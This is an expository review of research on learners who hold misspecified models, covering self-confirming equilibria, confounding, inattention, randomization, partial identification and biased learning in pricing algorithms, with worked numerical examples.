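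Underconfidence is less likely to last than overconfidence. Suppose the worker thinks his ability is only 0.3. At an effort of 2 he produces 6 on average and infers a return of 6/2.3, or about 2.6, which makes an effort of 3 look best. At an effort of 3 he produces 8 and infers a return of about 2.4, which makes 2 look best. He keeps moving between the two levels, and no single return fits his output at both. An overconfident worker doesn't keep switching like this because his estimate of the return rises with his effort.

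To survive every rival, the model must also start with a prior close to the equilibrium belief, with a probability of at least 1/α on the parameter values that support its self-confirming equilibria. Suppose the worker initially considers returns of 1, 2 and 3 equally likely. A rival model could contain the same mistake about his ability but have nearly all its prior probability on a return of 1 and the tiny remainder on the truth. By the time he is certain that the return is 1, the rival's average likelihood is about three times that of his own model, so he switches if α = 2. Ba concludes that someone who wants to change a person's mind with a new model should propose it early.

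A slightly different model can replace a learner's current one just as a very different model can. If she would abandon a model for the true one, she would also abandon it for a close alternative made by mixing a little of the truth into each of its predictions. But if she considers only close alternatives of the same form, such as other straight lines, she may keep many more wrong models. She can also consider too many alternatives. If the number is unlimited, one may fit the noise well enough to make her abandon even the true model. In a 2023 revision, Ba adds that a simple wrong model with an entrenched prior can be more durable than a correct one.

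In the made-up schools, the comparison never favours the correct rival, because both models predict the same pass rates. With α = 20, the botanist stuck at 0.5 would typically switch to a rival with the correct germination rates after about 26 trials, but only if she takes θ into account.

A learner might also keep her models but act more cautiously because she suspects that none of them is correct. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025), this concern weakens when a model explains past observations well. Such caution would not protect the learner in the made-up schools, because her model explains everything she observes.

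### Attending only to what seems relevant

A learner can test or compare models only with data she has examined. In Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues' theory, she notices only the data that her current model implies are useful for her decisions, and she abandons the model if those data become infinitely less likely under it than under the correct one. They assume that she could also observe the results of options she didn't choose, for instance by watching other people, so any lasting error comes from inattention rather than a lack of experiments.

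Their main example is a patient who buys a cold medicine that does nothing. She recovers quickly from 60% of her colds whether she takes it or not, but she is certain that the figure without it is 20%. She will pay for the medicine if it raises her chance of a quick recovery by at least 35 percentage points. She tracks the colds she treats, finds that 60% end quickly, and credits the medicine with a gain of 40 points. She sees no point in tracking untreated colds because she thinks she already knows the result.

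Now suppose she is unsure whether the figure without medicine is 20% or 30%. The gain would be 40 points in the first case and 30 in the second, so she has to observe some untreated colds before she can decide. After 50 of them, the odds in favour of 60% over 30% would typically be about 15,000 to 1. Both of her original figures were wrong, but she discovers the mistake because her uncertainty led her to collect this data.

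Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues show that some errors can persist whatever the learner's goals, provided the environment stays the same. These include false beliefs about which she is completely certain, models that rule out outcomes that do occur, and models that ignore something that helps predict the outcome. Leaving out a confounder is an error of the last kind. A learner who thinks family income is unrelated to test scores has no reason to sort pupils by income, even if she has the records. The opposite error is easier to discover, because a learner who wrongly thinks income matters but is unsure how much may compare the income groups and find no difference.

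They use the theory to explain Steven Levitt's study of a bagel seller, a trained economist who made sensible quantities of bagels but persistently set the wrong prices. To calculate profits, the seller had to know how many bagels sold at the current price, but he did not have to estimate how many would sell at another price. Levitt nevertheless found the mistake in the seller's own data.

The theory relies on some extreme assumptions, as Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues acknowledge. In the model, the patient gives her full attention to anything that might prove useful, so she would eventually notice her mistake if she assigned even a tiny probability to the truth. They defend these assumptions as a simplified way to describe people who have never thought of the alternative and for whom attention takes a little effort.

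### Random play and repeated tests

In *Learning Within Rational-Expectations Equilibrium*, Norman (2012) argues that wrong beliefs should be rare in the long run. In his model, a government and many individuals each hold a hypothesis about the economy. From time to time they collect a sample, test the hypothesis, and replace it with a randomly chosen one if it fails. They usually choose nearly the best action given their hypothesis, but take every possible action with at least a small probability.

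Occasional random actions produce the evidence that a self-confirming equilibrium lacks. Suppose the government that plans 5% inflation believes unemployment would be 10% at zero inflation. If it sometimes plans zero and the public expects this, unemployment stays near 5%. The gap of 5 points is far larger than the noise, so even one such observation is strong evidence against the government's model. The government keeps this model only if its test fails to reject it, and the probability of that falls exponentially as the sample grows. Once the government has found the correct model, it switches away only if the test wrongly rejects that model, which also becomes exponentially rare.

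Norman proves that the agents are close to a self-confirming equilibrium almost all the time if their samples are large enough and their deviations from the best action are small enough. If accurate prediction matters to all of them, they are also close to rational expectations, which means their models are approximately correct.

Norman's result requires the correct model to be among those the agents can draw. It also assumes that the tests can detect any important error and that agents use broadly similar amounts of data. Cho and Kasa's policymaker also tests and replaces her models, but all of them may be wrong, and she does not keep trying policies that look bad under her current model, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

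The proof places no practical limit on how long the search takes. Suppose a model has four unknown coefficients, as in Norman's example, and a guess is good enough if each coefficient differs from its true value by at most 5% of its possible range. A uniform random draw succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts. If each test takes 100 months of data, the search takes about a million months on average. A cleverer search could be much faster, but the theorem does not describe one.

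Random actions may also fail to reveal confounding. The doctor who treats mostly mild cases sees a gain of 24 points from a useless treatment. Suppose she starts deciding 10% of her cases by coin toss but keeps all her records together. She then treats 77% of the mild cases and 23% of the severe ones, and the apparent gain falls only to 21.6 points. She records neither severity nor which cases the coin decided, so a model with the new recovery rates predicts her records perfectly and would pass any test based on them. Norman's theorem concerns predicting the data agents observe, and this doctor can do that without knowing what her treatment does.

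### Laboratory evidence

*Endogenous sample selection* (Esponda and Vespa, 2018) reports an experiment on whether people correct for biased data. Subjects repeatedly made choices under uncertainty. Their choices revealed useful information, but factors they could not observe biased it. Subjects who understood the selection would have had all the data they needed to account for it. Almost none did so optimally, although their behaviour was far from random.

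Esponda and Vespa describe a subject's behaviour with a threshold and compare a treatment with selection to one without it. Their supplement gives the following results.

| | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| Mean threshold, subjects who converged | 1.90 | 2.29 |
| Median threshold, subjects who converged | 1.75 | 2.38 |
| Mean threshold at round 100, all subjects | 1.88 | 2.26 |

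The difference in means is nearly the same whether or not we include the subjects whose behaviour had not settled. The experiment supports the assumption that people often take selected data at face value. It also shows that people may not correct a bias even when they have enough information to do so.

A later experiment by Esponda, Vespa and Sevgi Yuksel tests something closer to the theory of attention: base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when interpreting evidence about it. For example, suppose 10% of people have a disease and a test gives the right answer for 90% of both the sick and the healthy. Of 1,000 people, 90 sick and 90 healthy would test positive, so a positive result means a 50% chance of disease. Someone who neglects the base rate would say 90%.

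Subjects in the experiment faced a prediction problem of this kind many times and could see the history of outcomes. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues report that one group received some of the underlying numbers at the start, while another had to learn them from experience. The group given the numbers was significantly less likely to use the outcomes to correct its mistake. This fits the cold-medicine example, since people who think they can already work out the answer have less reason to look at the data.

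Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues describe an experiment on visual attention in which experienced radiologists searched lung X-rays for cancerous nodules. Many failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times as large as the average nodule, even when eye-tracking showed that they had looked straight at it. This is at most an analogy for causal learning, because a causal learner has to notice a pattern across many observations that may each look ordinary.

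None of these experiments tests Ellis and Spiegler's plausibility rule. An experimenter could test it by showing subjects how contaminated each study is, letting them decide which to use, and checking whether they later treat those studies as uncontaminated. The experiments also don't test Ba's prediction that an entrenched prior makes a learner more likely to keep a wrong model over a correct rival.

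The experiments are also short compared with the limits in the theory. Even if she sorts her studies by θ, the researcher with normal noise needs about 125 of them to see that her predictions fail. A mistake that survives 100 rounds may therefore still be temporary. Evidence from outside the laboratory covers longer periods. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite research on Indonesian seaweed farmers who persistently neglected the size of the pods they planted, although they had the data to choose better from their own experience. But researchers can't control what such farmers believe at the start or what they pay attention to, so it is harder to tell which theory explains the mistake.

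## Ways of gathering and reading data that remove the bias

A learner who discovers that her model is wrong still has to find the true effect, and more data of the same kind will not help her. Manski explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) that only better data can reduce an identification problem such as confounding.

### Stricter standards

The simplest remedy is to use only cleaner studies. In the confounded case with β = 0.1, c = 0.6 and d = 0.5, the bias is 0.15θ̄, so halving the plausibility threshold halves the bias, but it also halves the number of studies the researcher can use. With N opportunities, the random error in her estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.98/√(Nθ̄).

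The threshold that minimizes her average squared error is roughly the cube root of 21/N, where N is the number of opportunities. With 10,000 opportunities, it is 0.13, which leaves a bias of 0.019 and a random error of about 0.027. With a million, it is 0.028, and the two errors are about 0.004 and 0.006. If she kept lowering her threshold this way as N grew, the bias would eventually disappear, but she would need eight times as many opportunities to halve her total error, compared with four times as many for an unbiased average.

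The botanist whose estimate of the germination rate is stuck at 0.5 would have to limit θ directly, because lowering the tolerance K would not change her estimate. If she used only trials with θ below 0.1, it would rise to about 0.86, close to the true 0.9.

### Combining contexts

A researcher who keeps a record of θ can remove the bias without a single clean study. In the confounded case, the correlation between x and y is 0.1 + 0.3θ. Studies at θ = 0.2 therefore show a correlation of 0.16, and studies at θ = 0.5 show 0.25. If she draws a line through these two points and extends it to θ = 0, she gets

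β = (0.5 × 0.16 − 0.2 × 0.25)/(0.5 − 0.2) = 0.10,

which is the true effect. She has replaced the false assumption that θ is 0 with the actual values of θ, and she doesn't need to know c.

The learner needs to know where θ is zero. If she records the two contexts as 0.1 and 0.4, her line gives 0.13 instead of 0.10. An error of scale doesn't change the estimate, because doubling every θ still gives 0.10.

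The effect and the strength of the confounding must also be the same in both studies. Suppose the effect is 0.1 in the first study but only 0.04 in the second, which then shows a correlation of 0.19. Her line gives an estimate of 0.14, which is larger than the effect in either study. With a third context, she could often detect such a problem, because the three points should lie on a line. She could not detect it this way if the effect changes steadily with θ.

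Extending a line beyond the data also magnifies noise. If she splits her observations equally between the two contexts, she needs about 6.4 times as many as she would need to estimate a simple average with the same precision.

If the learner uses an instrument, she should extrapolate the two covariances in the instrumental-variable estimate to θ = 0 and then divide, because the covariances change linearly with θ but their ratio does not. In the earlier example with π = 0.2 and κ = 0.5, this gives 0.02/0.2 = 0.10, the true effect. The estimate itself is 0.33 at θ = 0.2 and 0.53 at θ = 0.5, and extending a line through these values to θ = 0 gives 0.20, twice the true effect.

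Ellis and Spiegler call this approach triangulation and acknowledge that it would work in most of their examples. They exclude it because they require each study to identify the effect on its own, and also because researchers do not know which contexts will arise later and cannot repeat past opportunities. The last two reasons don't explain much, since anyone can fit the line afterwards if the old studies recorded θ.

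Another interpretation of their model gives a better reason. A researcher may know how good her own study is, but what she knows may be too detailed and informal to pass on. Her colleagues then see only that she considered the study good enough to publish, so they have no values of θ to draw a line through.

### Randomization

A lottery sets θ to zero, which makes the identifying assumption true. The pupils it assigns to small classes are a random sample of all the pupils, so their average score matches, apart from chance differences, the average if everyone had been in a small class. In Manski's terms, the lottery makes the unobserved scores "missing at random". Manski thinks an ideal experiment, in which everyone complies and nobody drops out, may be the only case in which researchers agree that this assumption is highly credible.

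The doctor who treats mostly mild cases could get the same benefit from a few of her patients. Suppose she lets a coin decide 10% of her cases, marks them, and compares only those. On average, both groups will have the same share of mild cases and 60% of each will recover, so the false gain disappears. Pooling these cases with the rest of her records, as she did before, removes little of the bias. With 10,000 patients, she would have about 1,000 marked cases, enough to estimate the gain with a standard error of about 3 points.

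Trying untested actions can fill gaps in a learner's knowledge, but it is not enough if her model excludes the truth. The doctor who gave up a better drug after one failure would learn its success rate if she kept trying it, because her model allows for the truth. Suppose instead that the learner who believes that y = bx chooses between one and two units at random. The average benefit is 1 from one unit and 4 from two, so a direct comparison correctly shows that the second unit adds 3. But her fitted line has a slope of 1.8, so if the second unit costs 2, she will refuse it even though her data show that it is worth taking.

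*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* describes a monopolist who keeps trying two prices and never reaches a stable belief. Both demand curves she considers underestimate how strongly customers react to price. As a made-up example, suppose average sales at price p are 10.5 − 2p, but she believes they are either 8 − p or 6 − p. Her best price would be 4 under the higher curve and 3 under the lower one.

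| Price | Sales on the higher curve | Sales on the lower curve | Actual average sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |

When she charges 4, the evidence favours the lower curve, and when she charges 3, it favours the higher one, so she switches between the two prices forever. The best price is actually about 2.63, which is not the price she would choose under either curve.

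A randomized experiment also measures the effect only for the people in it. Manski notes that experiments have no inherent advantage for applying a result to a different population. Substitutes for a lottery have the same limitation. For example, the Israeli limit of 40 pupils per class can credibly show the effect of class size for year groups whose size is close to a cut-off, but not for those far from one.

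### Measuring the confounding separately

When a lottery is impossible, a researcher may still be able to measure the confounding and subtract it. Ellis and Spiegler mention a "dry run" that calibrates the measurement.

In the made-up schools, a similar test given before the pupils entered their classes could reveal confounding. Class size can't have affected those results, so if the future small-class pupils already passed 20 percentage points more often, confounding explains the whole gap.

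This requires family income to affect both tests equally. Economists make a similar assumption, called parallel trends, when they compare changes over time between groups that a policy did and did not affect. Manski considers it questionable. A researcher who measures the confounding still needs an assumption, but she may find the new one easier to defend.

The botanist can run a cleaner test by sowing seeds that she knows are old. If 10% of them germinate, she knows that c is 0.1. Across all her trials the average θ is 0.5 and half of the seeds germinate, so

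0.5 = 0.5β + 0.5 × 0.1,

which gives the correct rate of 0.9. This rescues her from the belief in 0.5, and she no longer has to reject any trials.

A rough measurement of c removes most of the bias. In the confounded case with θ̄ = 0.5, the average θ is 0.25 and the bias is 0.075. If the researcher measures c as 0.5 when its true value is 0.6, she subtracts 0.0625 and is left with a bias of 0.0125. In general, the remaining bias is her error in c multiplied by d and the average θ.

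### Reporting a range

A researcher who can do none of this can still report every effect consistent with her data and with assumptions she is willing to defend. Econometricians call this partial identification. It avoids false certainty, though it does not pinpoint the true effect.

With θ̄ = 0.5, the average correlation in the studies she uses is 0.175. Since d is 0.5 and the average θ is 0.25, she knows that

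β = 0.175 − 0.125c.

If c could be anywhere between −1 and 1, β lies between 0.05 and 0.30. The next table gives the ranges for other thresholds and for a researcher who is sure that confounding inflates the effect.

| Plausibility threshold θ̄ | Long-run estimate assuming θ = 0 | Range if c is between −1 and 1 | Range if c is between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.25 |
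| 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.175 |
| 0.1 | 0.115 | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.115 |

Every range here contains the true effect of 0.1, but a range based on a false assumption can miss it. If she assumed that c was between −0.5 and 0.5 when it is really 0.6, her range at θ̄ = 0.5 would run from 0.11 to 0.24. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

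The most credible range rests on no assumption about how pupils ended up in their classes. In the made-up schools, half of the pupils were in small classes and 70% of them passed. The overall pass rate with small classes would be 35% if all the other pupils would have failed in a small class, and 85% if they all would have passed. The same reasoning gives 25% to 75% for large classes. The effect of small classes is therefore between −40 and +60 points. This range is always 100 points wide when every pupil experiences only one of two class sizes, so we can never tell from it whether small classes help or harm.

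Moderate assumptions can narrow such ranges considerably. In one of Manski's examples, the data on three clinicians imply that their patients' probability of survival with some treatment is between 0.4 and 0.7 for the first, 0.2 and 0.6 for the second, and 0.5 and 1 for the third. If the probability is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. Neither limit comes from the first clinician's range, although that range is the narrowest. The assumption of equal probabilities would fail if one clinician saw milder cases than the others.

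Manski reports that researchers often consider research useful only if it yields a single number rather than a range. The statistician William Cochran, who had helped propose a cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, later judged that the errors it allowed for were too large to be useful. Researchers also have professional incentives to report strong findings. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2020), Manski examines possible justifications for giving in to these incentives and concludes that certitude has some appeal in limited contexts at most.

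Ellis and Spiegler say that identifying assumptions help researchers agree, among other advantages. Manski instead expects researchers to disagree about strong assumptions and to agree more widely on a range that rests on weak ones. The dispute over Tennessee's class-size experiment supports Manski, since researchers who accept the same figures disagree about whether the randomization worked.

A stronger objection is that someone still has to decide what to do. In a speech accepting a Frontiers of Knowledge Award, Manski (2026) argued that false certainty harms policy because it hides the value of further research and of strategies for coping with uncertainty. One such strategy is to minimize maximum regret, the largest possible gap between the result of a decision and the best result one could have achieved.

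Suppose a programme is worth its cost if its effect, β, is above 0.15, and the range for β is 0.05 to 0.30. Adopting it for everyone could lose up to 0.10 per person, and rejecting it could lose up to 0.15. If a planner adopts it for 60% of people, her regret is at most 0.06 per person wherever β lies in the range. If the true effect is 0.1, she loses 0.03 per person on average. A planner who was certain that the effect was 0.175 would adopt the programme for everyone and lose 0.05. If the first planner picks the 60% by lottery, she also gets randomized data for her next decision.

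### The same problem in learning algorithms

Companies that set prices by algorithm can create confounding in the way the doctor does. Nambiar, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2019), in *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification*, study a seller who observes market conditions x, sets a price p and then sees a demand of

D = bp + f(x) + ε.

She wrongly assumes that f is linear. The part of f that her line misses affects demand, and it is usually correlated with the price because she also bases her price on x. It therefore acts as a confounder even though she has recorded x.

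Their solution is to add a small random shock Δ to every price. A computer generates the shock, so it is independent of x and ε. This gives

Cov(Δ, D) = b Var(Δ),

and the seller can find b by dividing the covariance by the variance. The shock is an instrument that she has made herself.

She has to use it as one. In simulations where b is −0.9, Nambiar and colleagues compare this method with an ordinary regression on the full price, which contains the same kind of random shocks. Their supplement gives these average estimates for different degrees of misspecification:

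| How far f is from a straight line | Using the shock as an instrument | Ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|
| Very far | −0.94 | −0.50 |
| Moderately far | −0.90 | −0.66 |
| Close | −0.90 | −0.86 |

The ordinary regression goes wrong because most of the variation in price is still not random. But Nambiar and colleagues point out that it performs better overall when f is close to a straight line, because it uses the data more efficiently.

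The shocks correct the estimate of b, but they don't correct the straight-line model of demand. The seller's prices approach the best ones that a straight-line model can produce, but she keeps losing revenue at a steady rate compared with a seller who knew the true demand.

*Dynamic Selection in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Li, Luo and Zhang, 2023), first circulated as *Self-fulfilling Bandits*, shows how confounding and the choice of data can combine to bias an estimate. In its example, an agent sees a number v between 0 and 1 and chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 15v plus an error that is correlated with v. If she took the risky option every time, a regression would put the coefficient at 17 instead of 15. But she takes the risky option, and learns about it, only when she expects it to be worth more than 1. In 500 simulated runs, her estimate mostly ends up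 near 2 or 10.

An agent who believes the coefficient is 2 takes the risky option only when v is above 1/2, and the data from those periods confirm her estimate. Confounding alone would cause an error of 2, but with her selection added, the error is 5 or 13 in the opposite direction. Occasional random choices would not remove this bias if she pooled them with the rest of her data. Li and colleagues use instruments for both v and the agent's choice, which lead her to the true value.

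A later paper, *From Confounding to Learning* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2025), examines when a company has to create its own random variation. It considers platforms such as food-delivery services, which see the prices and quantities of completed sales but not the demand curve. If demand fluctuates while supply is stable, those sales trace out the supply curve, so higher prices seem to go with higher demand.

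The platform can use its own service fee as an instrument, even if it bases the fee on past sales, because it sets the fee before the latest unpredictable change in demand. This works only if the platform's model accounts for everything that could have predicted that change. Natural variation in supply also helps. Over T periods, the platform needs to add random noise to its fees only if the variance of supply is below roughly 1/√T, and the total cost of this experimentation grows like √T.

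An algorithm gains little from a variable that could serve as an instrument if it treats that variable as just another input. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reports a test on confounded data about ticket demand in which several standard bandit algorithms received the instrument as an additional input. None did better than choosing at random, while a method that used the variable as an instrument did much better.

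Competition makes the problem harder because the effects of each seller's experiments are mixed with the effects of her rivals' reactions. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, study firms that begin with independent random prices and then repeatedly choose the price that looks best according to their own sales, using models that leave out competitors' prices.

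For example, suppose two firms have no costs and each sells 12 − 2p + q units, where p is its own price and q is its rival's. In the Nash equilibrium both charge 4, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 6. If their random prices average 3, each firm at first correctly estimates that raising its price by 1 reduces its sales by 2, and it calculates a best price of 3.75. When both firms raise their prices together, each firm's sales fall less than they would have if only its own price had risen. Each firm therefore underestimates how sensitive customers are to price and raises its price again.

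Baek and colleagues prove that if the initial experiments vary little and the process runs long enough, prices in such a case approach the monopoly level of 6. If the random prices average 5, the later prices stay near 5. The initial randomization was sound, but the firms kept learning from prices that were no longer random.

Baek and colleagues cite two other papers from 2026 in which firms keep adding independent random changes to their prices, and prices then converge to the Nash equilibrium. If the firms' experiments are correlated, prices can again end up too high. Sellers could also observe all their rivals' prices and control for them, but *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) calls this a strong assumption in markets with many sellers.
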